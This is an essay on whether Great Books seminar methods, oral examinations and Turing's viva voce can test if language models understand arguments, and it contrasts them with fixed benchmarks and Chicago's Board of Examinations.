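# The Great Books seminar as a test of whether language models understand argument

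## The seminar, the language model and the meaning of understanding

A Great Books seminar is a small class that discusses one primary text at a time, such as Plato's *Republic*, rather than a textbook or commentary about it. The teachers ask questions and do not lecture. The students answer from what they have read, often by arguing over the exact words of a passage, which teachers of literature call close reading. The format took shape at Columbia University around 1920. Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, and Mortimer Adler, a young philosopher on his faculty, made it famous in the 1930s.

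Adler thought a student could talk fluently about a book by relying on a few remembered phrases. Some people now suspect the same of language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. If asked for Plato's case that philosophers should rule, a model will produce a good summary in seconds. That summary may come from a grasp of how the argument works, or from the argument's surface form, meaning the wording that thousands of earlier summaries share. Questioning in the Chicago manner is one possible way to tell which.

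### From Columbia to Chicago

John Erskine, a professor of English at Columbia, first proposed the course in 1917, and his colleagues turned it down. They objected that students could not master so many works so quickly and that most classics lost their essence in translation, according to the University of Chicago Library's *The Great Ideas* (2002). Some had spent their careers on one or two of the books that Erskine wanted undergraduates to finish in a week. He ran education programs for American troops in Europe during the First World War, then returned and won the argument. The course, General Honors, opened in 1920 according to Columbia Magazine's *The Beginnings of the Great Books Movement at Columbia*, or in 1921 according to *The Great Ideas*.

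Erskine's list had about eighty works. Students read one a week for two years, in full where possible and mostly in translation. Erskine asked them to read at a decent speed the first time rather than aim for perfect comprehension. Each section had two leaders so that neither could dominate the conversation. They asked questions and clarified the discussion when it became confused, but claimed no authority on the book.

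Adler took the course as a student and from 1923 led a section of it with Mark Van Doren. He came to disagree with Erskine on a point that matters for testing whether someone understands an argument. Erskine treated all the books as literature and thought it presumptuous to dispute with them. Adler thought that a work of philosophy makes claims, and that its readers have to decide whether those claims are true. Columbia Magazine illustrates his view with Aristotle's claim that some men are slaves by nature. On this view, disliking the claim is no reason to reject it. Readers should reject it because it would divide humanity into two species, which is impossible.

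In October 1929 Adler described the course to Hutchins, who was thirty, had just become president at Chicago, and had read very few of the books. According to Adler (1977), in *The “Chicago Fight”*, Hutchins proposed that the two of them teach it to freshmen. The catalogue limited the class to twenty invited students, who would meet once a week for two hours over two years and receive no credit until the end. Adler chose the twenty after interviewing about eighty. He remembered Hutchins as a witty interrogator who caught students out on "vague or airy statements". The University of Chicago Library dates the first class to autumn 1931, but Adler's date of 1930 is probably right. He names a freshman who joined that year and recalls visitors examining the class the following June.

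Two of those visitors, Stringfellow Barr and Scott Buchanan, took charge of St. John's College in Annapolis in 1937 and built a degree around the seminar, adding only mathematics and science. Hutchins and Adler started a monthly class for Chicago business leaders in 1943. The Great Books Foundation, founded in 1947, supplied cheap reprints to reading groups and advice to the libraries that hosted them. By the mid-1950s it had set up more than 7,000 courses around the country.

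The adults in those groups took no examination, and the seminar did not need one. At Chicago, as elsewhere, discussing a book was separate from taking an examination on it. Twenty students shared a two-hour class, which gave them an average of at most six minutes each to speak, and any student could rely on what a neighbor had just said. Leaders trying to keep a conversation going also tend to rephrase half-formed answers, which is good teaching but makes the answers hard to grade.

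Students were graded outside the seminar discussions. At the end of the first year, Hutchins and Adler set a written paper that began, "Discuss the Renaissance in the light of the books of this course." Outsiders questioned each student aloud for half an hour. The rest of the college also separated teaching from grading. From 1931, according to the University of Chicago's *History of the Core*, the grade in each of the new survey courses depended on one six-hour examination at the end of the year.

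A proposal to test language models with a Great Books seminar could mean grading a discussion or holding an oral examination (a viva voce), in which the examiner can fit each question to the last answer. The Chicago precedent for finding out what somebody understands is mostly the oral examination.

### How a language model learns from text

Developers first collect text, usually from web crawls, books and articles. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every token that might come next.

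Suppose the passage begins "Death is nothing to" and the next word in the original is "us". If the model gave "us" a probability of 5%, the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise that probability a little, then moves on to the next token. Developers call this stage pre-training. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the prediction task as the source of a model's general command of language.

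Few companies publish how much text they train their models on, but the Allen Institute for AI released everything that went into its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. If Erskine's eighty works average a hundred thousand words, his reading list comes to about eleven million tokens, so the model was trained on about half a million times as much text as a General Honors student who finished every book would have read. The books themselves would be a tiny fraction of the training data. Essays, study guides and lecture notes about them could take up far more of it.

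This procedure does not determine how the model gets the next token right. The model can store the phrase, and it can also learn regularities that hold across many texts, including some about how reasons support conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes pre-training in the second way, as a process in which the model gradually discovers abstract features and the relations among them and uses these to make sense of new inputs. A large model does a good deal of both, and it remains uncertain which of them produced any given answer about a given argument.

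A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To change that, developers add a second stage called post-training. They train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. In one common version, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions supply the reward. In another, the reward depends on a check that software can run, such as whether a sum is right. This second kind of reward has helped produce what developers call reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

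Post-training uses far less text than pre-training. For the Olmo 3 family, it used 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pre-training figure, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). It still has a large effect on how a model behaves under questioning, because this is when the model learns what sort of answer people reward, whether for being right or for being agreeable.

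An examiner can also paste a text into the conversation, and the model then works from it directly, much as a student does with the book open. Ettinger and colleagues give their model's limit as 65,000 tokens, which is enough for most of Plato's dialogues but not for the *Republic*, and the larger commercial models accept several times that. An examiner can therefore question a model about a text that was not in its training data, if such a text exists.

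### Benchmarks and their troubles

Researchers usually compare language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed scoring method. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions at about undergraduate exam level, on subjects from chemistry to law. By the end of 2025 the leading models were scoring above 90% on it. Because the questions are fixed and marking the answers requires no judgment, anyone can repeat the test and expect much the same result.

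Whether the result means what people take it to mean depends on the test's validity, the degree to which the test measures what its makers say it measures. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, a model that does well on an intelligence benchmark with high validity is in some sense intelligent, but a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if the benchmark's validity is low.

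A test's reliability is the degree to which the same performance gets the same mark from different examiners or on different occasions. This is separate from whether the marks measure what they are meant to measure, and a test can have either property without the other. If students of Descartes were graded on how many sentences of the *Meditations* they could recite, any two graders would agree, but the marks would show almost nothing about who could follow the argument. An hour's talk with a good philosopher might show a great deal, though a second philosopher might give a different grade.

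Benchmarks also suffer from contamination, a problem that human examinations share only in part. A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data includes the test questions, the text under discussion, or other people's discussions of that text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more narrowly, for training on the evaluation's own questions, and lists it among the reasons why many common tests give limited insight into how models perform in practice. For a famous book, the broader sense is the one that matters, because the training data may include many essays that answer the examiner's question even if it does not include the question itself.

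Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement-learning experiments in which the training data already contained the test. Spurious rewards, which do not track whether an answer is correct, then raised scores as effectively as real ones. An observer who saw only the scores would have concluded that the model was learning mathematics from its feedback. For their own experiments, the Olmo team removed from the reinforcement-learning data whatever overlapped with the earlier training stages, which they could do only because they had all of the data to search. An outsider examining a commercial model has no such access. The model was very probably trained on the great books and may have partly memorized them, so it is safest to assume that its training data overlaps with any test based on them.

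### What it is to understand an argument

Psychologists who study reading have a scheme that fits this worry well. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) proposed a model of how readers get from the sentences of a text to its meaning and its gist. The same researchers added a further level in a 1983 book, and the resulting scheme distinguishes three things a reader may take away from a text.

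A reader represents a text at three levels. The lowest is the surface form, the exact wording and syntax. The next is the textbase, which holds the propositions the text states and the links among them, but not the wording. The highest is the situation model, the reader's picture of what the text is about, which draws on prior knowledge.

In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson illustrate the difference with two sentences about heart valves. A reader who has formed a correct textbase can reproduce the sentences by rote and say that they concern valves, but cannot work out how the heart will behave without some picture of the chambers and how they are arranged.

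Richter and Schotz (2018) note in *Textverstehen* that a reader who had only the surface form of a text could, "at least theoretically", repeat it without having understood it. Graesser and Zwaan note that readers in most cases keep the exact wording of only the clause they are currently processing. Someone who can still discuss a chapter a week later is therefore usually working from more than its wording. The same inference is not safe for a language model, because it is trained directly on wording, so a test of its understanding must first rule out repetition without understanding.

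A short argument will show the levels at work. The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing is good or bad for a person except what that person feels.
2. The dead feel nothing.
3. So being dead is not bad for the person who is dead.

Someone with the surface form can finish the sentence "death is nothing to…". With the textbase, one can put the premises in fresh words and say which line is the conclusion. The situation model takes in things that the three lines leave out. A life has a stretch with feeling in it, then an end, and after the end there is nobody to feel anything. Anyone who pictures that can see that the argument gives no comfort about a painful illness, since the dying still feel, and that it does not touch a widow's grief. (Kintsch's own examples are mostly about physical things like hearts and turtles.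 Applying the scheme to an argument stretches it a little: the reader has to model what the premises are about and also which claims depend on which.)

In "Understanding Why" (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills ties understanding why something is so to a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation and restate it in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons, including in a similar case where the details have changed, and they can supply the right reasons when given the conclusion.

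The similar case is the most important part of the test, as two variations on Epicurus show. In one, an enemy spreads lies about a man after his funeral. In the other, a thief empties a man's house while he is in a dreamless sleep. Neither victim feels anything at the time, so an examinee who has held on to the phrase "feels nothing" will say that by Epicurus's reasoning neither is harmed. That is right about the dead man but wrong about the sleeper, because the argument requires feeling to have stopped for good, and the sleeper will wake up and find his house empty. The wording of both cases suggests the same answer, so the examinee has to use the structure of the argument to tell them apart.

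Hills's list needs one adjustment here, because she is concerned with understanding why something is *true*, and many people understand Epicurus well but think he is wrong. For an argument, the examinee has to show how the premises would support the conclusion if they were true, and what would happen to the conclusion if one of them were false. For instance, if souls survive death and can suffer, the second premise is false and the argument no longer offers comfort.

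Epistemologists disagree about how to classify these abilities. Sullivan's *Understanding* reports considerable agreement among them that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding why. Many of them conclude from this that understanding is a kind of practical know-how, but Sullivan rejects that inference. An examiner does not need to settle this disagreement, since both sides would look for the same performances. A deeper objection is that something could have every ability on the list and still understand nothing. That objection is harder to set aside, and no list of abilities will answer it.

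### What makes evidence better

Almost any correct answer is some evidence of understanding. Comparing examination methods requires knowing how strong that evidence is. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the examinee understands, divided by its probability if the examinee does not. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The further a test's results tend to be from 1, in either direction, the better the evidence it gives.

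Suppose 80 in 100 examinees who understand Epicurus get the sleeper right, as do 20 in 100 of those who do not. (These figures are invented, and so are the ones below.) A right answer then has a ratio of 4, and an examiner who began with even odds on whether the examinee understood should move to 80%. For a request to complete the slogan, the figures might be 95 and 80, so a right answer has a ratio of about 1.2 and should move the same examiner to only 54%. A wrong answer to either question has a ratio of one quarter, so an easy question can be quite informative when the examinee fails it, even if a pass is nearly useless as evidence.

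The troubles of testing can all be described by their effect on this ratio. Contamination raises the denominator, the share of examinees without understanding who answer correctly. If essays about Epicurus and the sleeping man were common in the training data, perhaps 70 in 100 of these examinees would get that question right, and the ratio would drop from 4 to about 1.1. Unreliable marking moves every ratio toward 1. A grader who gives the wrong mark a quarter of the time reduces the original 4 to less than 2.

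Ratios from several questions can be multiplied only if nothing besides understanding links the answers. In that case, two questions with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 16. But a model that has memorized one good commentary may use it to pass both questions, and in a live conversation the examiner's second question may reveal part of its own answer.

An examiner could estimate the bottom number of the ratio for human students by trying the questions on people who have skimmed a summary but never opened the book. It is much less clear how to do this for language models, because there is no agreed set of models that are known to lack understanding but are just as fluent. Any ratio for a model therefore rests partly on a guess about what fluency can do without understanding.

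## The case for examining by conversation

Some people think the best way to find out whether somebody understands an argument is to ask about it, listen to the answer, and base the next question on whatever the answer leaves in doubt. Adler held this view about students, and Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, applied it to machines in 1950. People who have only memorized some phrases may give one good answer, but they will rarely give five in a row to questions they couldn't foresee. In terms of likelihood ratios, follow-up questions reduce the share of examinees who pass without understanding.

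### The examinations in General Honors 110

Parts of two written papers survive in Hutchins and Adler's *Final Examinations, General Honors Course 110* (1931). In one part of the June 1931 paper, students had an hour to answer two questions out of nine. One question was "Write an introduction to a book entitled 'Plato and the Platonists.'" Another required them to compare nine writers, from Plato to Francis Bacon, as exponents of the scientific spirit. A student who divided the hour equally between two questions would have had a little over three minutes for each writer.

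A student could do fairly well on such questions with one good sentence about each author. Hutchins and Adler seem to have worried that students might use the same preparation for two answers. According to the University of Chicago Library, students who wrote on the Renaissance in the first part could not also answer a second-part question on Erasmus, Montaigne, Rabelais and Francis Bacon.

The June 1932 paper was harder to prepare for. Students had to argue either that European thought had progressed since the Greeks or that education had increasingly failed to regain their level, without attacking the other side or looking for a compromise. One optional question was to define the novel the way Aristotle defines tragedy. A student can't answer that by reciting Aristotle, because they have to work out which parts of his definition depend on the stage.

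Other questions began from a passage. One quoted Aristotle's argument that happiness is the final end, because we choose honor, pleasure and virtue partly for its sake but never choose it for the sake of anything else. Students had to discuss the passage with reference to six later thinkers, including John Stuart Mill. A student might write that Mill agrees with Aristotle, since both make happiness the final end. That student may know that Mill meant pleasure and the absence of pain while Aristotle meant a life of virtuous activity, and be offering a first approximation, or may only have noticed the word "happiness" in both books. A grader with only the paper has to guess which, but an examiner can ask the student whether a man who dozes contentedly through his whole life is happy by both accounts.

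Adler relied on oral examinations to remove this kind of guesswork. Scott Buchanan and Stringfellow Barr came from the University of Virginia to examine students in June 1931, and Mark Van Doren and Richard McKeon came from Columbia a year later. At half an hour a student, a class of twenty took ten hours. As Adler remembered it, the visitors exposed shallow talk "full of clichés that had stuck in their memories". He also held that no examination by a course's own instructors, written or oral, could have shown whether the students understood what they were saying.

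He did not explain why a student's own teachers would fail at this, but some reasons are easy to suggest. After a year of discussion, students use many of their teachers' phrases, and the teachers tend to assume a student understands the thought behind a phrase because they have it in mind themselves. They also know what a student usually means and make allowances, where a stranger would have to ask. And the students have had a year to learn which answers please their own teachers, but don't know what will please the visitors.

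The evidence for Adler's claim is thin. He published this account more than forty years later, and it includes no marks with which to compare the orals and the written papers. He also says he invited the examiners partly because he wanted his friends to visit. Van Doren had taught the course with him at Columbia, so the panel, though new to the students, already knew the books and Adler's way of discussing them. Still, an examiner who did not teach the class is less likely to mistake a familiar phrase for a thought. The same precaution makes sense for a language model, because the people who trained it or wrote its practice questions are badly placed to judge its fluent answers.

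A second group of students took the exams in a slightly different format. George McElroy was at the university's high school when Hutchins and Adler opened the course to some of its pupils in 1932. In his memoir *Great Men of the Great Books* (2010), he recalls that his first-year final was the one the college students took. He had to identify ten of fifteen excerpts from the year's reading and comment on each in relation to the whole work, and he had a week to write. For the oral exam, pupils appeared in pairs before three outside examiners, drawn from a panel of four that included Buchanan, Barr and the novelist Thornton Wilder. McElroy got an A, and his partner, who later became Yale's expert on Plato, got an A–.

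### What the questioning was like

McElroy's class began with the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*. Hutchins asked a boy named Dick Cragg whether he found the two books alike or different. Cragg said that both had a lot of fighting, with someone always crashing someone else over the head. Hutchins then asked whether Cragg would exclaim that some other book was Homeric if he found one soldier in it crashing another over the head. He was treating Cragg's reason as a general rule and applying it to a new case, where it was plainly too broad.

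The class tried again and called the poems epics. Hutchins asked what an epic was, and someone said it was a long poem. He then asked what a poem was, and what poetry was, and after two hours nobody had a satisfactory definition. When a girl in the following year's class also tried to define an epic by its length, Hutchins and Adler pressed her until she decided that a poem was a lyric up to 24 stanzas and an epic after that. She had presumably heard, correctly, that epics are long, but the questions showed that she had no other basis for her definition.

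Hutchins could ask what followed from whatever a student said, so he did not have to predict any of these answers, and students could not prepare by learning his questions in advance. But the method depends on an examiner willing to hear a good answer. Adler held Hume in contempt, and McElroy's account of Adler on Hume suggests that Adler was not always willing.

McElroy's most striking story is about Milton's *Areopagitica*, a 1644 pamphlet against the licensing of books before publication. McElroy had come back to sit in on a class soon after Hutchins had confronted anti-communists in the state legislature. Hutchins asked him to state Milton's argument for free speech and a free press, and he did. Hutchins, deadpan, said, "Now, Mr. McElroy, you don't really believe that, do you?" McElroy gasped and said that of course he did. For the next hour and a half, Hutchins maintained that free speech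 was a danger to society while the whole class kept arguing against him, which left half an hour for *Paradise Lost*.

A student could have answered Hutchins's opening request from a decent encyclopedia, but for the rest of the session the students had to see which of Milton's reasons an objection affected and whether the others still supported the conclusion. The session was an ungraded class, and as an examination it would have had two faults. First, Hutchins moved from what Milton argued to whether McElroy could defend free speech, and a student can understand an argument well without being able to defend it against objections. Second, McElroy complains that Hutchins attacked his preliminary points so quickly that he never reached the argument they were leading to, and an examiner who does that learns little about what the student had in mind.

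On another day McElroy disliked a conclusion that the rest of the class had accepted, but he could not say what was wrong with it. Adler remarked that he had made a face, and Hutchins proposed to see whether there was anything behind it. McElroy still had no argument, but his objection may have been good. People often need until the next morning to work out what their objection is, so at least for them, a failure under live questioning is weaker evidence than it seems.

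An examiner can be gentle. Maurine Kornfeld, who read Aquinas with the same two men in the early 1940s, recalls in University of Chicago Magazine's *The university of utopia* that they were always "very kind and gentle". She was shy and remembers answering only once, so anyone who wanted to know what she understood would have had to talk to her alone.

### Two tests for words without thought

Talking to students reveals little if the questions are poor. In *How to Read a Book* (1940), Adler describes a class for future lawyers that he taught with Malcolm Sharp of the Chicago law school. The students had had several weeks to read about a hundred pages of Locke on civil government. Adler and Sharp started with simple leading questions about Locke's views on liberty and rights. The students answered, but they could have given the same answers without opening the book.

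Adler then asked for the most important words in the essay, and had to write several on the board himself before anyone joined in. The students said the words were all familiar, and one pointed out that some appeared in the Declaration of Independence. When Adler asked what Locke meant by them, he got few suggestions. Most of the class had not noticed that Locke uses his main terms in several senses, so that natural liberty, for instance, differs from civil liberty. By the end of the hour the students admitted that perhaps they had not read the book.

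The opening questions had a likelihood ratio close to 1 because the students had absorbed plausible answers from American political talk. The question about Locke's meanings was a better test because people don't distinguish the senses in that talk as Locke does. A language model has absorbed far more talk about Locke than those students had, so the choice of question matters even more for a model.

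An examiner can also give too much away by stating the argument. Hutchins once told a class reading Lucretius, the Roman poet who set out the Greek theory of atoms, to write down only the conclusions of the next part. The students brought in statements of every sort. When Hutchins put the argument on the board, they immediately saw which statements were premises and which were conclusions. Adler took this to show that they could reason but could not yet read. An examiner who states the argument and then asks whether it is valid does not test the skill those students lacked, which was finding the argument in the text.

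Adler recommends testing whether a reader understands a proposition by asking the reader to restate it in different words and to give an instance of it, real or imaginary. His example is a maxim from metaphysics, "Nothing acts except what is actual." Many students had repeated it to him with an air of wisdom, but few could restate it, for example by saying that a thing that does not exist cannot do anything. When they couldn't, he asked for an instance. He was satisfied if a student said that nobody postpones a baseball game because of possible showers. He called the fault he was looking for "verbalism", the habit of using words without regard for the thoughts they should convey or the experiences they should refer to.

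Adler says of restatement that it "never fails to detect the counterfeit of understanding". His stories support only half of that. They show that students who cannot restate a claim usually do not understand it. They do not show that students who can restate it usually do, since a nimble student may swap one abstract word for another and have no better idea what the sentence is about. This is a serious weakness with language models, which produce paraphrases very easily. Asking for an instance is more demanding, because the examinee has to get from the words to some situation that they describe. (Adler allows that some scientific claims need laboratory experience before anyone can give an instance.)

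An example soon stops being a test once it is published, however. Farnam Street's *Mortimer Adler on Understanding What You Read* reproduces a conversation in which Adler put both tests to Charles Van Doren, who revised *How to Read a Book* with him. Van Doren said that nothing merely potential could hurt him, and gave the example that a possible thunderstorm could not wet him. His answer is correct, but the 1940 edition already has the baseball game and the possible showers, and the revised edition has possible showers that fail to make the grass grow. Another example about rain would be almost no evidence that someone who had read either edition understood the idea.

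An examiner can use a follow-up question to test whether someone understands the maxim that merely possible things cannot act. Baseball clubs sometimes postpone games because of a bad forecast, so the examiner can ask whether a merely possible storm caused the postponement. Someone who understands the maxim will answer that the forecast and the club's worry about it are actual, and that these caused the postponement. An examinee who knows only that possible rain does nothing will either deny that clubs behave this way or give up the maxim.

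### Turing's viva voce

Turing also used follow-up questions to test understanding. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had declared in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners often play this game already, without the human competitor, when they hold an oral exam, or viva voce, to find out whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

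Turing then imagined an oral exam for a machine that had written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it would not scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator gets it to agree that Dickens's genial Mr. Pickwick reminds it of Christmas in a way, then argues that Christmas is a winter's day and that Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The machine says that the interrogator cannot be serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one and Christmas is special.

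The interrogator suggests "a winter's day" in response to the machine's answer about scansion. The phrase keeps the meter but changes the sense, so the machine needs a new reason to reject it. In the exchange about Pickwick, a few harmless admissions seem to lead to an absurd conclusion. To avoid it, the machine has to draw a distinction that nobody has mentioned yet. A stored commentary on the sonnet would be unlikely to include Pickwick.

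Turing did not know whether Jefferson would still say that the machine was merely signalling artificially. He thought only that, if its answers were as "satisfactory and sustained" as those in his dialogue, Jefferson would no longer call it an easy contrivance, like a recording of someone reading a sonnet. Turing wrote both parts of the dialogue, so it describes what success would look like but is not evidence that a machine can achieve it.

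In *Turing Test*, Rapaport (2006) describes the oral examination as a version of Turing's game in which the candidate passes by convincing the examiner that he or she understands the material. This version is better for examining a language model than the famous one, because the model does not have to pretend to be human and the examiner can ignore whether its answers come too fast or run too long.

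Rapaport traces the idea back to Descartes, who granted in 1637 that a machine might say fitting words when somebody touched it in a particular place, but denied that it could arrange its speech "to reply appropriately to everything that may be said in its presence". Descartes was thinking of a device with a fixed stock of responses, and people can say too many different things for any such stock to cover.

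In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by simple tricks such as changing "my" to "your" and repeating the user's sentence. According to Rapaport, there are many anecdotes of people who took it for a human being, though nobody had tested this in a controlled experiment. Weizenbaum thought that Eliza refuted Turing's test. Eliza is less of a problem for an oral examination. A therapist may answer every remark with a question, and Eliza's users had come to talk about themselves, but an examination candidate who answered "What is an epic?" with "Why do you ask about epics?" would fail.

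In April 2023 the literary website Artefacts of Writing put Turing's questions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT recognized the line as Shakespeare's and discussed sensibly, at some length, what spring, summer and winter stand for, but did not mention that "a spring day" breaks the meter. When asked about Pickwick and Christmas, it agreed that readers might connect the two and did not notice the trap. This was one conversation with a model now several generations out of date. Even so, the opening replies could pass for a good student's commentary and the last could not, as a defender of the viva would predict of an examinee that can comment on a text better than it understands it.

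### Why follow-up questions are hard to prepare for

Suppose an examiner publishes ten questions in advance and will ask one of them. A student who understands nothing can pass by memorizing ten answers. Now suppose the examiner has ten possible follow-ups to each answer, which depend on what the student has just said. To be ready for any conversation of five questions, a student who relied on memory would need answers to 10 opening questions, 100 second questions, 1,000 third questions and so on, 111,110 in all. A student who understands the argument can work out each answer when the question is asked.

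This arithmetic overstates the examiner's advantage. One stock reply will work on many branches, and most examiners have favorite questions. If the next question depends on the last answer, a shrewd candidate can also steer the conversation toward familiar topics. The trillions of words a language model has learned from may include the substance of a great many of the answers needed, and the model can combine this material in new ways.

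The better version of the argument rests on how the candidate produces answers, not on counting. Nobody can store a reply to everything, so a candidate who keeps answering unexpected questions well must have some way of working out the answers. If the candidate still answers well when the examiner changes a premise, reverses the conclusion or brings in Mr. Pickwick, as Turing's examiner does, the candidate is presumably keeping track of which claims support which, since little else would give the right answers across so many changes. Turing was willing to accept that as enough. Some philosophers think that a system could do all this and still understand nothing, and more questions will not change their minds.

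A live examiner can also choose questions to suit each examinee's answers. Suppose two examinees explain why Epicurus thought death was nothing to us. If one says that death is natural, the examiner can ask whether earthquakes are natural too, to see whether the examinee realizes that this was never Epicurus's reason. If the other says that the dead feel nothing, it is more useful to ask whether a murderer who kills a sleeping man painlessly has harmed him. On Epicurus's premises, being dead is not bad for the victim. An examinee who understands the argument will either accept that or say which premise to reject. A written paper could include both questions, but each examinee would then face one that didn't suit their answer.

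### The essay and the thinking behind it

Since chatbots became common, philosophy teachers have had a practical reason to return to conversation. Smithson and Zweber (2024), in *Reviving the Philosophical Dialogue with Large Language Models*, argue that the undergraduate essay was already a poor guide to a student's thinking before chatbots. They imagine four students who might in principle submit the same essay. One pastes the question into ChatGPT. Another copies the structure of a sample paper and changes the examples. A third writes down the first objection and the first reply that come to mind, and both happen to be good. A fourth goes through several drafts, throws out weak objections, considers several replies and settles on the most obvious one, which is also important.

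If two writers produced the same essay and only one had done the thinking, the essay would be no evidence of which one. Smithson and Zweber call this gap between the product and the process behind it the "thought-process gulf". They add that Harvard students were already selling outlines for the final essay examinations in the late nineteenth century. A teacher who wants to ask whether a student understands a step in an essay cannot get an answer from the page. Plato makes the same complaint about writing in the *Phaedrus*.

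Smithson and Zweber think a teacher can use dialogue to examine students on "not just what they do say, but what they would say". When a student offers a long list of objections, the teacher can ask for the best one. If the student recites the lecture notes, the teacher can ask about something the lecture left out. A student can still bluff, but must keep it up while someone who knows the subject keeps pointing it out.

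Even so, they do not recommend oral examinations for ordinary courses. A teacher with three or four classes of thirty students has no time for them. Confident talkers have an unfair advantage, and anyone can go blank on a bad day. They also point out that philosophy calls for slow, careful thought rather than quick wit. They propose instead that students argue with a chatbot in writing, edit the exchange down to four pages and hand it in with a link to the full transcript. The teacher grades how well the student follows a single thread of argument, regardless of who wins.

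Together, the teachers graded roughly 500 of these dialogues in 2023 and suspected misconduct in two. Over the same period they graded more than 300 essays and proved dozens of violations, most of which involved chatbots. These figures cover only the cheating they noticed, and no independent measure shows that the students who submitted dialogues understood more. The teachers explained the difference partly by saying that ChatGPT did not naturally ask for clarification or challenge a bad move, which made a faked dialogue easy to spot. They conceded that developers could train a model to do both.

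Their objections to oral examinations are much weaker when the examinee is a language model. A model does not fall ill or freeze in front of strangers, it is available for as many hours as someone will pay for, and the examiner can let it work through a problem at length before it answers. The examiner can also save the conversation, return to the third question, and ask a different fourth one to see how the model responds. This was impossible in Chicago, where Buchanan and Barr could follow only one line of questions with each student and had to infer how the student would have handled the others.

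## The case for fixed and controlled questions

A good oral examination gives every examinee a different test. Adler considered this a merit, but others at the same university objected that nobody can tell which of two students did better if one faced harder questions or a less patient examiner. They wanted a long written exam with the same questions for everyone and the right answers settled in advance. Most people who test language models now work this way. The more careful ones also write pairs of questions that differ in a single respect, to see which part of a question affects the model's answer.

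### The Board of Examinations

The rival tradition at Chicago was slightly older than the Great Books course. Chauncey Boucher, the dean of the college, proposed comprehensive examinations under an independent examiner's office in May 1928, more than a year before Hutchins arrived, according to Boyer, in *A Twentieth-Century Cosmos*. The Board of Examinations began work in 1931. As Boyer describes it in *Charles H. Judd, an Empire of Testing, and the “Science of Education”*, its full-time staff had trained in psychology and educational methods. They attended the lectures, drafted the questions in consultation with the teachers and marked the papers themselves. By 1937 some papers took up to eight hours, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *So you think you can comp?*

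Louis Thurstone, a psychologist who did pioneering work on the analysis of intelligence tests, ran the Board until 1938. He made each paper public as soon as students had taken it, which ended the trade in old papers at fraternity houses and forced the Board to write a new paper every time. Markers did not know whose work they were reading, and they set the grades from the distribution of scores before anyone looked up the names. If the instructors disagreed about the answer to a question, the Board either revised the question until they agreed or dropped it.

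That last rule makes marking very reliable, but it restricts what an examiner can ask. "Does Mill agree with Aristotle about happiness?" is a good question partly because well-read people argue about it. Under Thurstone's rule, the examiner would have to replace it with a narrower one whose answer no instructor disputed, such as whether Mill defines happiness as pleasure.

But some of the Board's questions tested more than recall of facts. In the first year it issued nearly a thousand samples, some of which Time magazine printed. In one, students had to decide whether a typical educated Egyptian of 1600–1200 BC would have agreed with each of 17 statements, disagreed with it, debated it or found it meaningless. The statements included "the earth moves around the sun" and the claim that comedy is superior to tragedy as a form of drama. A student who had memorized the lectures on Egypt probably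 had no ready answer about comedy and would have to work out whether the Egyptian could even have made sense of the comparison, yet a clerk with an answer key could mark the result in seconds.

Ralph Tyler, who became examiner in 1939, argued that separating teaching from examining freed teachers from "apple polishing relations" with their students. He also argued that it produced tests a student could not pass just by remembering one instructor's favorite illustrations. Adler might have accepted these reasons. He too thought a student's own teacher was the wrong examiner, but he disagreed with Tyler about what the examiner should do.

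### A test of thinking

Tyler suspected that American schools did not teach students to think and that teachers had no way of finding out. He and his colleagues spent three months writing a 290-question test and gave it to 1,407 strong students competing for 34 Chicago scholarships. This was probably in 1939, since one question was about how a major European war would affect the price of wheat. Students had three hours, or about 37 seconds a question. Time reported that most questions supplied the facts and required students to draw conclusions from them.

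One set of questions used Wallace Stevens's poem "Disillusionment of Ten O'Clock". In the poem, respectable people in white nightgowns go to bed and dream of nothing strange, while a drunken old sailor, asleep in his boots, catches tigers "in red weather". Students had to classify statements as consistent with the poem, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it. According to Tyler's answer key, the statement closest to the poem's meaning was that life is now too uniform and standardized. Another statement was that drunkenness is a terrible vice.

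Three quarters of the students took the poem for an argument for temperance. The poem contains the word "drunk", and people usually speak of drunkenness with disapproval, so a student who responded to familiar wording would choose the temperance statement. The question misled about a thousand students at once, and no examiner had to be in the room. But the answer sheets can't show why each student chose that statement. Some may have marked it as consistent only because nothing in the poem denies that drunkenness is a vice, which is a defensible use of "consistent". Buchanan or Barr could have found out by asking the student one question.

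The students got 57% on a section that tested their memory for facts, while only 42% of them could make sense of the literary passages. A single grade would have hidden this difference. The difference does not quite prove that the students were better at remembering than at thinking, because the questions about the passages may have been harder, and Tyler had no version of those questions that differed only in what it asked the student to do.

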